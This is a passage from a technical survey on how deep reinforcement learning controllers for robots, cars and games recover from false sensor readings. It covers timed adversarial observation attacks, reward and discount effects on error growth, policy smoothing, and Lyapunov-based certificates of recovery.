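"Success" meant something different in each kind of task. In TORCS, the car usually crashed or went out of control. In Pong and Breakout, the paddle missed the ball and the average score fell sharply. For the four MuJoCo bodies, the criterion was a significant drop in total reward, with no fixed threshold.

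The TORCS result is the clearest evidence for Young and Pugeault's claim about a single inaccurate observation. The adversary caused one wrong steering command, within the range the policy itself uses. Every later reading was correct, but the car still crashed. So one false reading can cause a trained deep policy to fail permanently, at least if it comes at a bad moment.

The other results are weaker evidence for that claim. The policy loses a point when it misses a ball, but it can play the next ball as well as before. The hopper lost much of its reward after one altered step, but it could have either fallen or stumbled for a long time. The attack on the walker altered three steps, so this experiment doesn't show that altering one is enough to make a two-legged robot fall. Sun and colleagues also report how many steps were altered but not by how much, so it is hard to tell whether an ordinary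 sensor fault could produce the same readings.

The size of the improvement over earlier work depends on the comparison. Sun and colleagues write that the 2017 method had to alter 25 per cent of the steps in an episode, but in their rerun it needed only six steps in Pong and five in Breakout. In those games, the new method is therefore better by a factor of two or three. The gap is far larger in TORCS, where the new method needed one step and the 2017 method needed about 80 out of 400. But the 2017 method only works when the possible actions form a fixed list, so the TORCS comparison used a different policy with seven steering positions.

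A count of steps also doesn't show how long the error lasts. Sun and colleagues estimate that a MuJoCo step takes about 4 milliseconds, so the five-step attack on the cheetah lasts about 20 milliseconds. The false angle of attack reading that mattered on Qantas Flight 72 lasted about 400 milliseconds, or 100 such steps. For a fast controller, a test with one false reading may therefore be much milder than a real sensor fault.

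### Why a chosen moment differs from a random one

Whether a car can recover from a brief steering error depends partly on when the error happens. A driver who jerks the wheel on a wide, straight road has time to steer back, but at the entrance to a bend the same error can put the car into the barrier before any correction takes effect. In one of Sun and colleagues' example runs, no steering error at step 36 would have taken the car dangerously far from the middle of the road, but some error at step 64 would have. In another run, the dangerous moments clustered between steps 105 and 135, as the car approached a corner.

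The 2017 method tended to intervene on the straight instead, between steps 65 and 95. It intervenes when the policy strongly prefers one action over the others, and the preference was strong on the straight because there was a lot of reward to gain. The strength of the preference is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a wrong action would do. That harm depends more on how close the car is to the edge of its region of attraction.

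Attacks are much less efficient when they are not timed for particular moments in an episode. Sun and colleagues report that Kos and Song (2017), who altered images at regular intervals, had to alter about 120 observations per episode to affect performance.

A rough calculation relates the worst case to ordinary faults. If 30 of the 400 steps in an episode are dangerous, as in the run with the corner, and a quarter of false readings at those steps would cause a steering error bad enough for a crash, then a single false reading at a random moment has about a 2 per cent chance of causing one. An adversary who chooses both the moment and the error causes a crash every time. With random false readings, the chance of at least one crash reaches 50 per cent after about 37 readings. The one-in-four share is invented, but the example shows how a policy can pass most random tests and still be unsafe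 on a machine whose sensor fails every day.

A search for the worst moment can prove that a fatal false reading exists, while random tests estimate how often one would occur in use. That estimate relies on the assumption that faults are unrelated to what the robot is doing, which can easily be wrong. For example, a hard footfall might shake a loose connector just when the robot is least able to cope with a false reading.

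Engineers could use the same search to concentrate their tests of a controller on the moments when an error is most likely to matter. When Sun and colleagues tried out the predicted attacks in TORCS, the model's predictions of the critical moments were correct 81.5 per cent of the time.

### Erasing a controller's memory

A false reading can also corrupt the memory of a policy that has one. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, tested how well a policy performs after its entire memory is erased. The policy was a recurrent network that controlled a five-fingered robot hand. It trained in simulations with randomly varied physics, so it had to infer during the task how each hand and cube behaved, and it could store that information only in its memory.

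The memory tests consisted of 10,000 simulated trials. In each trial, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, each time bringing a new face to the top. The first flip was the slowest, and after several flips the average time settled at about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds faster than the first. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, the researchers erased the policy's memory without changing its readings or the state of the hand and cube.

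The next flip took longer, but not as long as the first flip of the trial, and the times then fell again. The failure rate stayed close to zero. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to the position of the cube, which already sat well in the hand when the memory was lost. The average times include only trials that reached all 50 flips, so they exclude any slow recovery that ended with a dropped cube. The low failure rate suggests that such cases were rare.

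A reset leaves the memory blank, which the policy can handle because every trial starts that way. A false reading leaves a memory that looks normal but is wrong. Akkaya and colleagues came closer to this situation in another test, where they kept the memory but suddenly changed the physics, so that what the policy had learned about the cube no longer applied. The hand then failed more often than after a reset. They suggest that the policy kept choosing actions that suited the old physics.

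This makes it plausible that a wrong memory is more dangerous than an empty one, but doesn't prove it. The new physics may simply have been harder, and it lasted for many flips. After a single false reading, by contrast, the later readings are correct, so the policy can start to correct its memory at the next step.

How long that would take is unclear. The physical hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after it had been stuck on one difficult rotation for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that the policy had by then "forgotten" how the cube moves during a flip, because it had observed an almost motionless cube for several seconds. If so, a false reading might also fade from its memory within seconds. At 12.5 actions a second, the policy could still take dozens of actions based on a partly wrong memory in that time.

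### Pokes and taps on real machines

Akkaya and colleagues tested the policy on the physical hand with several disturbances that were not part of its training. They poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe, which disturbed the state. They put a rubber glove on the hand and tied fingers together, which changed the physics. They also covered the hand and cube with a blanket, which interfered with the cameras. The policy still managed several rotations and flips each time, but the researchers didn't measure how much worse it performed.

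They did measure the effect of less accurate readings. With sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces, the best policy completed an average of 26.8 rotations and flips before it failed or reached the limit of 50. With camera estimates of those angles instead, the average fell to 12.8. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large. The errors were present throughout, so this comparison is closer to the cart-pole tests with lasting disturbances than to a test with one false reading.

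More recently, Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network without memory to balance a pole on a cart in simulation, then ran it on a physical cart-pole. When the researchers gave the pole single taps, the network recovered from leans of up to about 14 degrees. Training runs had stopped whenever the pole leaned more than 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees), so the network recovered from larger leans than it had practised on.

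The controller recovered quickly from taps in one direction and slowly from taps in the other. The mechanics of a cart-pole are the same on both sides, so the difference probably comes from the trained network. A test that pushed the pole from only one side could have been misleading about how quickly the controller recovers.

The taps moved the pole itself, and the sensors reported its new position correctly. However, Xu and Tran list the masses, lengths and motor constants of their machine, so one can estimate the effect of a false reading. The motor takes between −10 and 10 volts, and in training the voltage changed every 0.01 seconds. Suppose the pole is upright and at rest, so the correct voltage is about zero, and a false reading makes the policy apply 10 volts for one step. If the voltage then returned to zero and stayed there, the pole would begin to fall as if it had started at rest,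 leaning about 1.2 degrees.

A tap of 14 degrees is therefore a much harder test than one false reading near the upright position. About ten full-voltage errors in a row, or a tenth of a second of wrong actions, would have the same effect as the tap. So this controller can very probably correct itself after a single false observation while it is balancing, as long as the cart has enough room on its track. A possible exception is a machine that calculates speeds from successive angles, because a false angle would also corrupt the speed estimate, and the policy could then take several wrong actions.

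This recovery depended on training with an accurate model. Xu and Tran trained a second network of the same design on a simplified model that ignored friction. It balanced the pole in simulation, even on the detailed model, but failed in three of five laboratory runs even though nobody touched the pole. In the other two, it kept the pole up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly.

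Xu and Tran also simulated both networks from a wide range of starting states. They counted a run as a recovery if the pole was within 0.05 radians of upright throughout the last second of a 40-second run and the cart had never moved more than 0.2 metres from the centre. On the detailed model, the network trained on that model recovered from 57 per cent of nearly 81,000 starting states, and the other network from 20 per cent. The percentages don't measure the full size of either region of attraction, because the researchers picked many of the states near ones that had already led to recovery. But they show that two networks can balance a pole about equally well in ordinary simulated runs and still differ greatly in how large an error they can recover from.

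## Why training leaves errors to grow, and how training can be changed

Xu and Tran's two networks suggest that how a controller is trained can greatly affect its recovery without a visible difference in its ordinary performance. Researchers have attributed the growth of errors to the reward, the objective that training maximises, the discount factor, policies whose actions change too sharply with the observation, and the limited range of situations in training. Each explanation suggests a change to training, and gains support if that change reduces the growth.

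### Rewards that leave part of the state free

Young and Pugeault point out in the *GIFT* paper that the reward for the Control Suite's humanoid walking task constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, classify the task as one that also penalises effort, but such a penalty doesn't specify a pose for the arms and legs. Two walks with different limb movements can therefore earn the same reward. If an error moves the robot from one of these walks to the other, the reward doesn't change, so training doesn't teach the controller to correct the error.

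The simple tasks fit this explanation, since their rewards are highest at one fixed state and SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on them. But those tasks also have only four state variables and no foot contact with the ground, which could also explain the negative exponents. Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on the same tasks despite the same rewards. A PPO walker trained on the ordinary reward learned to stand with an exponent of only 0.0084, so a free dimension allows errors to grow but doesn't guarantee that they will.

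GIFT (Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning) is a better test, because it changes the reward and keeps the physics and the learning algorithm:

1. Train a policy on the ordinary reward.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states, without randomness in its actions. Keep the observations from the run with the highest total reward as the *reference trajectory* T.
3. Continue training the same policy with a new reward for following T. The task reward plays no further part.

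At each step, the new reward needs a target. GIFT finds the entry in T that is closest to the current observation o(t) and takes the entry after it as the target, τ. The reward then depends on how close the next observation comes to that target:

reward = 1 / (1 + κ² · |o(t+1) − τ|²),  with κ² = 17/3

The reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42, 0.15 at a distance of 1, and less than 0.002 at a distance of 10. Since the distance covers every number in the observation, a misplaced arm now lowers the reward even if the torso is exactly right.

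The formula for this reward does not include time, although Young and Pugeault write that the reward promotes convergence in time as well as in space. If an error puts the robot a little ahead in its stride, the closest entry in T is a later one, and the robot loses no reward by staying ahead. The reward therefore encourages a return to the same cycle with shifted timing, for which the lowest possible maximal exponent is zero.

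The table gives the exponents after fine-tuning. A ratio of 10 means that the exponent fell to a tenth of its earlier value.

| Task | SAC exponent after GIFT | Ratio of old to new | PPO exponent after GIFT | Ratio of old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.0036 | 12 | 0.0065 | 1.3 |
| Walker, walk | 0.0047 | 14 | 0.0526 | 0.9 |
| Walker, run | 0.0106 | 7.9 | 0.0635 | 1.7 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.0057 | 11 | 0.0036 | 3.2 |
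| Humanoid, walk | 0.0034 | 56 | 0.0048 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.0040 | 51 | 0.0064 | 1.5 |

After fine-tuning, SAC's exponent on the humanoid walking task fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, so a small displacement took about 200 steps to double instead of fewer than four. Walking performance did not decline, as the average reward went from 919.6 to 939.7. This is strong evidence that the ordinary reward is one cause of error growth in SAC's policies. A comparison with equally long training on the ordinary reward would have been useful, because the fine-tuned policies had more training than the originals, but extra training seems unlikely to explain a 56-fold reduction.

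Every exponent stayed positive, but values as low as SAC's are weak evidence of chaos, and the SAC results could also reflect stable cycles. The shape of the new reward may also leave very small displacements uncorrected. Close to the target, the reward falls in proportion to the squared distance, so a miss of 0.01 lowers the reward by about 0.0006 and a miss of 0.0001 lowers it by about 0.00000006. A learner that estimates rewards from random samples can hardly detect differences this small.

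In Young and Pugeault's results, GIFT lowers PPO's exponent by at most about a factor of three, although they state that it lowers the exponent by about an order of magnitude for both algorithms. On the walker's walking task, PPO's exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526 and the reward fell from 960.5 to 903.8. The rise in the exponent is smaller than the uncertainty between training runs, so GIFT probably made little difference to stability there.

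PPO's low exponents on the humanoid tasks are not evidence of good control, because even the best of its 128 runs was a poor one to imitate. After fine-tuning, the humanoid's score on the standing task fell from 83.5 to 13.3 out of 1,000.

Young and Pugeault also report that SAC's reward on the humanoid tasks rose by 9 per cent on average. Most of that rise comes from running, where the new average of 345.5 has an uncertainty of 93.5. The gains on standing and walking were under 3 per cent.

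The tests of GIFT used only tiny displacements, so they don't show how large an error the robot can recover from. Young and Pugeault warn that convergence may be poor from starting states far from the reference trajectory, and that the trajectory itself may pass through states that the motors can hardly influence. The reward formula also suggests that fine-tuning provides little guidance on how to return after a large error, because far from the trajectory the reward is close to zero whichever way the robot moves.

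### Objectives that ignore divergence

Another approach keeps the task reward and adds a penalty on divergence. In their 2024 paper, Young and Pugeault did this for Dreamer V3. From a given training state, Dreamer's learned model generates three possible futures, each 15 steps long. All three start from the same recurrent memory and differ only in their random draws. The method then adds the following term to the loss that policy training minimises:

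added loss = sum over 15 steps of [Var(S(t)) + Var(H(t))]

S(t) stands for the three predicted states at step t and H(t) for the three recurrent memories. If the three futures spread apart, the variances rise and so does the loss.

The variance measures divergence imperfectly because new random draws enter at every step. The policy can reduce the penalty by damping displacements, but also by choosing less random actions or moving toward states where the model's predictions vary less.

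The short horizon also makes the penalty much more sensitive to fast growth than to slow growth. Suppose a displacement measured by a single number receives a new random error of the same size at every step. If displacements grow at 0.16 per step, as with Dreamer's walker, the variance summed over 15 steps is about nine times what it would be without growth. If they grow at 0.025 per step, as with Dreamer's balanced cart-pole, it is only 1.3 times as large. The penalty should therefore help the walker more than the cart-pole.

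Young and Pugeault also tested most of the policies with normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of up to 1, on every observation. None of the policies had trained with noise. The last column of the table compares the two versions of Dreamer under that noise.

| Task | Exponent with penalty | Change in exponent | Change in reward without noise | Reward under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
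| Point mass | −0.0275 | From positive to negative | +11 | – |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.0231 | −7% | −8 | Better |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.0235 | +58% | +85 | Better |
| Walker, stand | 0.0654 | −61% | −11 | Similar |
| Walker, walk | 0.1405 | −13% | +2 | Better |
| Walker, run | 0.1106 | −18% | +52 | Better |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0283 | −16% | −63 | Similar |

Only the point mass became convergent. The walker stayed clearly chaotic when it walked, and a displacement of 10⁻⁴ would still grow to 1 in about 66 steps with the penalty, compared with 57 without it. Each figure is an average over three trained policies, so a change as small as the 7 per cent on the balancing task may be due to chance.

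The improvements under noise don't match the changes in the exponent. Of the three walker tasks, standing had by far the largest reduction in the exponent, but its score under noise stayed about the same. On swing-up, the exponent rose from 0.0149 to 0.0235, but the policy performed better under noise. It also received more reward without noise, so it may just have learned the task better. Even so, these results are a reason not to use the exponent alone to measure robustness to bad sensors.

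Young's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (Young, 2026), brings the two methods together. It describes the penalty on divergence as a tuneable trade-off between task performance and predictability. The cheetah may show this trade-off, because its exponent fell by 16 per cent and its reward by 8 per cent.

Young argues that controllers without guaranteed predictability are unsuitable for real-world use. But predictability and recovery are separate aims, so evidence that a training method improves one does not show that it improves the other.

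### How much discounting explains

Discounting can also leave errors to grow, and in a linear loop it is possible to calculate by how much. Suppose training minimises the discounted sum of squared deviations and squared actions, with a penalty on every number in the state. If a deviation grows by a factor g at each step, its squared size after t steps is proportional to g^(2t), and discounting multiplies this by γ^t. The total cost is finite only if γg² is below 1, which means

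g < 1/√γ

An optimal controller must keep growth below this limit, but may allow any slower growth. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discounted LQR* that the optimal gain K guarantees only that √γ(A + BK) is stable. The matrix A + BK, which governs the real loop, may still be unstable.

With γ = 0.99, deviations can grow by at most 0.5 per cent per step, which is an exponent of 0.005. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) derives the corresponding result in continuous time. If the weight on future costs decays with a time constant τ, discounting adds 1/(2τ) to the growth rates of the loop, and a stabilising solution exists only if τ is large enough. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of about 100 steps, so 1/(2τ) is again about 0.005 per step.

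In one of de Brusse and colleagues' examples, the system returns to rest without a controller, because the eigenvalues of A are 0.97 and −0.97. The optimal controller makes this system unstable when γ is between 0.02 and 0.12, but the loop is stable again above 0.12. A very short-sighted controller can be worse than none, because it reduces the immediate cost with actions that make later deviations larger.

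Such discount factors are far below 0.99, where the effect is small. In the one-number system x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), an optimal controller with γ = 0.99 stabilises the system whenever a is at least 1.0102, even if the penalty on deviations is tiny. At this γ, discounting can leave the system unstable only if deviations grow by about 1 per cent or less per step without control. The cart-pole in the experiments by Xu, Lee and colleagues had a growth factor of 1.066, which is above that limit.

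The walker's exponents are about 0.16, which is 32 times the limit for a linear loop at γ = 0.99. The quadratic cost would allow such growth only if γ were below about 0.72. The time scales are also evidence against discounting as the main cause. A displacement of 10⁻⁴ grows to full size in 57 steps, and a reward 57 steps ahead still has 56 per cent of its full weight. If this growth regularly made the walker fall, the lost reward would count heavily in training.

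But the limit of 1/√γ doesn't apply to the Control Suite's rewards, because they are bounded. The limit exists because a squared deviation can grow without bound and make the total cost infinite. A reward between 0 and 1 has a discounted total between 0 and 100 at γ = 0.99, however fast two runs separate. If many postures earn nearly the same reward, displacements among them have almost no effect on the total. Even a quadratic cost doesn't rule out chaos in a nonlinear loop, since the total cost stays finite if displacements stop growing at some small size.

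Near its reference trajectory, GIFT's reward behaves much like a quadratic cost on every observed quantity. If the fine-tuning used γ = 0.99, the linear theory would allow exponents of up to about 0.005, and four of SAC's six exponents after fine-tuning were below that value. This may be a coincidence, because exponents this small can barely be distinguished from zero in runs of 1,000 steps.

One remedy is a higher discount factor, γ. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) gives an easily computed lower bound on γ that ensures exponential stability under strong assumptions. Such bounds can be much higher than necessary. In the example from de Brusse and colleagues, the loop is stable from just above γ = 0.12, but an existing test confirms stability only from 0.97, and their own test from 0.30. A loop that fails such a test may therefore still be stable.

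The cost can also reward recovery directly. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target and that some permitted action can always reduce. Its cost for a single step is

βV(now) + ρ · max(0, V(next) − (1 − λ)V(now))

The first term penalises distance from the target. The second penalises every step in which V falls by less than a fraction λ. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the optimal policy makes the target locally exponentially stable despite discounting. Applying this to a walking robot requires a suitable V, which is hard to find. The proof also concerns the optimal policy, which deep reinforcement learning only approximates. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this gap with an inequality that limits how far a policy can fall short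 of the optimum and still stabilise the system.

For nonlinear systems, *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that discounted methods typically guarantee only *practical stability*, meaning the state ends up close to the target but may not converge to it. The paper obtains full convergence by also requiring the learner to find the correct LQR gain near the target. Practical stability would be enough for most robots, as long as the task tolerates the remaining error.

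### Steep and on-off policies

The steeper the policy's slope K, the more a small sensor error changes the action. Training may favour the most abrupt kind of policy, *bang-bang control*, in which each motor always pushes at full strength in one direction or the other.

Seyde and colleagues explain this tendency with a standard result from optimal control. If actions affect the physics linearly and carry no penalty, the benefit of a push is proportional to its strength, so whenever a gentle push helps, a full push helps more. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the push, the best action is either a full push or none. Only a penalty that rises faster than the push, such as its square, favours intermediate actions. The Control Suite's walking task for the two-legged walker has no penalty on actions.

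Seyde and colleagues tested how much the tasks need intermediate actions by training policies that could choose only −1 or 1 for each motor. These policies generally performed as well as ordinary ones with four algorithms. The ordinary policies also drifted towards extreme actions, especially on the walker and a four-legged robot. On the cart-pole, they swung the pole up with full pushes and then balanced it with actions near zero.

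An on-off policy has a slope of zero everywhere except at the points where it switches. A tiny false reading usually changes nothing, but at a switching point it can reverse a motor completely. A tiny displacement of the state usually gets no correction, just as when an actuator is at its limit. So in a simulation that runs in steps, the closed-loop exponent of a pure on-off policy equals its open-loop exponent, which may well be positive for an upright walker. This could partly explain why trained walkers let small errors grow, and counting how often their motors are at the limit would help test it.

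In tests by Seyde and colleagues, on-off policies kept about the same share of their normal score as ordinary policies did when sensor signals were stuck, missing, delayed or noisy, or when control was less frequent. Each comparison used 40 runs. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robot's body smooths out abrupt pushes. On-off control may explain why tiny errors grow, but these tests gave no evidence that it makes robots fail more often under larger sensor faults.

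Penalising large or rapidly changing actions made the policies smoother but only slightly more robust, and lowered the four-legged robot's score on the original reward. On tasks with sparse rewards, ordinary policies trained with an action penalty learned nothing, because they reduced the penalty by moving less and so never found the reward.

Other methods limit the slope itself. A policy is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if its action never changes by more than L times the change in the observation. An observation error of δ then changes the action by at most Lδ. But the limit also restricts how strongly the policy can correct real displacements. In the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 or less would make recovery impossible.

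For this reason, recent methods limit the slope only where a steep response seems unnecessary. One of them, L2C2, compares the policy's output at a training state with its output at a random nearby state, and penalises the difference. "Nearby" means within the distance that the system covered in one time step. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found three reasons why the original version had little effect:

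- It gave more weight to closer states, but measured distance by whichever state number had moved most. With many state numbers, at least one has nearly always moved close to the maximum, so almost every state counted as distant.
- Its measure of the difference between two outputs levelled off when the difference was large, which left training with no slope to follow exactly where the policy was steepest.
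- It averaged over all the sampled states, so a few very steep spots had little influence.

The revised version rescales the distance, uses a measure that doesn't level off, and gives more weight to the worst cases. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested it on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms and slightly noisy observations. The actions became smoother in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and the reward rose in all but one. On a fourth task, where a simulated four-legged robot has to move as fast as possible, stronger smoothing lowered the reward.

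They also trained policies in simulation for a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Over ten trials, the smoothed policy moved the joints more gently and used less energy than the ordinary policy, and followed speed commands about as accurately. When the researchers doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell under the ordinary policy but stayed up under the smoothed one.

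A sudden command resembles a false reading in that one of the policy's inputs jumps while the robot's body has not moved. But the command is genuine and lasts for more than a second, so the robot is supposed to act on it. The evidence is also a single video demonstration, with no count of falls. It suggests that smoothing might help with isolated sensor errors, but smoothing was not tested on them.

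*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) instead defines the nearby states as all those that could have followed the previous state. Its method moves the policy's action towards the average of the policy's actions across these states. This makes the action depend less on chance variation in a single step.

Another option is to limit how much the action changes from one step to the next. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) does this for aircraft, whose control surfaces move at a limited speed, and describes a trade-off between smoothness and accuracy. In the one-number example, suppose the controller u = −0.7x can change its action by at most 0.2 per step. If the system is at rest and one reading is wrong by 1, the limit reduces the largest displacement from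 0.7 to 0.24.

Suppose a real push moves x to 4, and the actuator can deliver at most 1. Without the limit on changes, the state falls to 3.8 at the next step and then returns to zero. With the limit, the correction builds up too slowly, and the state rises to 4.6 and then 5.12, past the edge of the region of attraction at 5. The limit makes the controller less sensitive to false readings but also less able to recover from real pushes.

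### Disturbances and states missing from training

Training can also include errors, but the kind of error affects what the policy learns. Consider the same one-number system with no limits on the action, trained with a penalty only on the average squared deviation of x. If noisy readings are the only disturbance, the best gain is about 0.37, and a displacement shrinks by only a sixth at each step. If the readings are exact but random pushes disturb the system, the best gain is 1.2, which removes a displacement in one step.

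| Training condition | Best gain | First displacement after one false reading δ | Steps until below 1% of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0.37 | −0.37δ | 21 |
| Random pushes | 1.2 | −1.2δ | 2 |

Training with noise produces a policy that reacts less to a false reading but takes longer to correct the resulting error. In this linear example, this policy's response to a single false reading is also the best one as measured by squared displacements. The policy could be a poor choice for a robot that is often pushed. Noise in training also doesn't necessarily improve a loop's margins, as Doyle's example showed.

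Beckers and Eldredge (2024), in *Deep reinforcement learning of airfoil pitch control in a highly disturbed environment*, studied how different training disturbances affect deep policies. Their simulated controller tilts a flat wing to keep its lift close to zero while the air around it accelerates up or down. They trained ten TD3 policies on smoothly varying disturbances and ten on sudden steps and impulses, then tested each group on 1,000 episodes of both kinds.

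The policies did well on the kind of disturbance they were trained on. They matched a linear LQG controller on sudden disturbances and outperformed it on smooth ones, although Beckers and Eldredge think a better linear controller probably exists. But doing well on one kind of disturbance didn't guarantee doing well on the other, and one policy became unstable on the kind it wasn't trained on. A change of disturbance alone could not make a stable linear loop unstable, because its displacements die out whatever kind of disturbance caused them.

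Beckers and Eldredge then trained ten more policies on a random mixture of smooth and sudden episodes. On each kind of episode, these did slightly worse than policies trained only on that kind, but their worst results were considerably better than those of policies trained only on the other kind. This is probably a good trade-off for recovery, since a slightly lower average matters less than an occasional loss of control.

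Training may have added to the problem by ending each episode as soon as the lift passed a threshold. This saved computing time on states that only poor control would reach, but a controller has to recover from those same states after a large error. Episodes in the Control Suite continue after a fall, though a policy that rarely falls late in training still gets little practice at getting up.

A learned policy can sometimes handle an unfamiliar disturbance. In a more realistic simulation of the airflow, Beckers and Eldredge trained policies on episodes with at most two gusts, then tested them on an episode with three strong gusts. The score was −77 with no control and between −80 and −209 with simple proportional controllers. The learned policies averaged 0 without pressure sensors and −26 with them. The sensors had helped in an episode with two average gusts but lowered the score in this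 one. Beckers and Eldredge suspect that the policies with more inputs had not finished learning.

A third kind of training uses an adversary that searches for harmful errors. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested several versions in Overcooked, a video game in which two characters cook and serve soup. Before the game starts, the adversary adds up to three items to the kitchen, such as an onion on a counter. The policy sees the changed kitchen correctly, so this is a displaced state, not a false reading. The table shows average scores in one of the six kitchens.

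| Training | Normal start | Random changes | Changes chosen by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer ordinary training | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| RADIAL | 288 | 48 | 51 |
| Varied starting states | 392 | 173 | 91 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 460 | 279 | 196 |

Longer ordinary training produced a policy that was excellent in the normal kitchen but nearly useless after a few harmless-looking changes. RADIAL, which trains a policy to withstand small adversarial errors in its observations, lowered the normal score by more than a quarter and gave little protection, presumably because an onion on the counter changes the observation by more than a small error. Starting the training games from varied kitchens worked much better.

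Wang and Liu point out that when a policy is trained directly against an adversary, the changes may disable it completely. It then never earns any reward in the changed kitchens, so reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from there. Their method therefore first trains the policy to act in the changed kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal and changed starts.

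Walking robots could face the same difficulty in training, although they differ greatly from a game with six possible moves per character. A robot's displacement can grow within a second, and gravity limits the time for correction. If an error always leads to a fall from which the policy can't get up, repeating that error in training produces many episodes with almost no reward and little information about how to avoid the fall. Smaller errors, or errors at less critical moments, would give the policy some successful recoveries to learn from.

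## What a proof of recovery requires

Changes to training can make recovery more likely, but they don't guarantee it. Young and Pugeault's GIFT method lowers the measured growth of displacements, but an error may still grow from some states. A guarantee has to cover every state in a specified set, including those no test run has visited.

### A certificate for one false reading

For a controller without memory, such a guarantee needs four things:

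1. A model of the system, with a known limit on how wrong it can be.
2. A *Lyapunov function* V and a set S. V is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step of the closed loop from any other state in S. S contains the states where V is at most some level c, so a run that starts in S stays there.
3. A bound on how far one false reading can move the next state. If the policy's slope is at most L, and changing the action by 1 moves the next state by at most b, then an error of δ moves it by at most bLδ. The displacement also can't exceed b times the actuator's full range.
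4. A proof that the displaced state is still in S.

Every later reading is correct, so V falls and the state returns to the target. An ordinary stability proof supplies the model, V and S. Only the bound on the displacement and the check that the state stays in S are specific to false readings.

Suppose V falls by at least a fraction κ at each step, and moving the state by a distance d changes V by at most ℓd. The state stays in S if

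(1 − κ)V(x) + ℓbLδ ≤ c

The one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u = −0.7x and the action limited to between −1 and 1, illustrates this condition. With V = |x|, the action stays within its limits and V halves at every step for |x| up to 1.43. If S is this range, then c = 1.43, κ = 0.5, L = 0.7, and ℓ and b are both 1. At x = 1 the condition becomes 0.5 + 0.7δ ≤ 1.43, so the proof covers errors of up to about 1.33, compared with 1.02 at the edge of S.

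The actuator's range gives a second bound. Whatever the sensor reports, the next state is at most 1.2|x| + 1 from zero, so it is inside S if |x| is at most 0.36. For those states, the proof covers false readings of any size.

Model error reduces these figures. If the true next state can differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.1, the largest error that the proof covers at x = 1 falls from 1.33 to 1.18. V is then certain to fall only while |x| is above 0.2, so the proof guarantees a return to within 0.2 of the target but no closer.

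The limit of 1.02 applies everywhere in S, so the state stays in S even if an error of that size occurs at every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theorem of this kind for bounded disturbances, under which the state never leaves S if no disturbance can raise V by more than κc in one step. In the example, κc is 0.71, which again gives δ = 1.02. The limit rises to about 1.79 if the loop starts at rest and at least two correct readings separate consecutive errors.

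Disturbance certificates for learned controllers can be limited to very small disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The paper allows for wind that changes the horizontal acceleration by at most 0.003, about one three-thousandth of gravity.

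### Why a proof covers less than the loop can survive

At x = 1, the real loop recovers from any single false reading, because the worst one sends the state to 2.2 and the loop recovers from any state with |x| < 5. The proof covers errors only up to 1.33, solely because it assumes the loop cannot recover from any state beyond 1.43. Engineers call this gap between what a system can do and what a proof covers *conservatism*.

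A larger set removes most of the gap. V also falls while the actuator is at its limit, as long as |x| is below 5, so S can extend to |x| = 4.9. The proof then covers any single false reading for |x| up to 3.25, close to the true limit of 3.33. Extending the set is much harder in a system with many state variables.

The shape of the certified set also matters. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-dimensional system in which every state in a square moves a tenth of the way to the centre at each step, so the whole square is safe. Earlier methods could certify only the largest region inside the square whose edge has a constant value of V. Here that region is a circle, which covers 79 per cent of the square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would cover only 8 per cent of the box. Yang and colleagues instead certify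 the part of the box where V is below a chosen level, after checking that the next state also stays in the box.

A similar gap appears in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. V falls over a larger area than the certified set, and the paper concludes that the real region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. A failed or narrow proof is therefore weak evidence that a controller is dangerous, because the cause may only be a poor choice of V or a calculation that was too coarse.

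### Including the controller's memory

If the controller has memory, S must contain combinations of the system's state and the memory. An earlier example had an estimate x̂ that moves nine tenths of the way towards each new reading, and a controller that applies u = −0.7x̂. Let e be the error in the estimate, x̂ − x. As long as the action stays within its limits,

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.7e(t),  e(t+1) = 0.3e(t)

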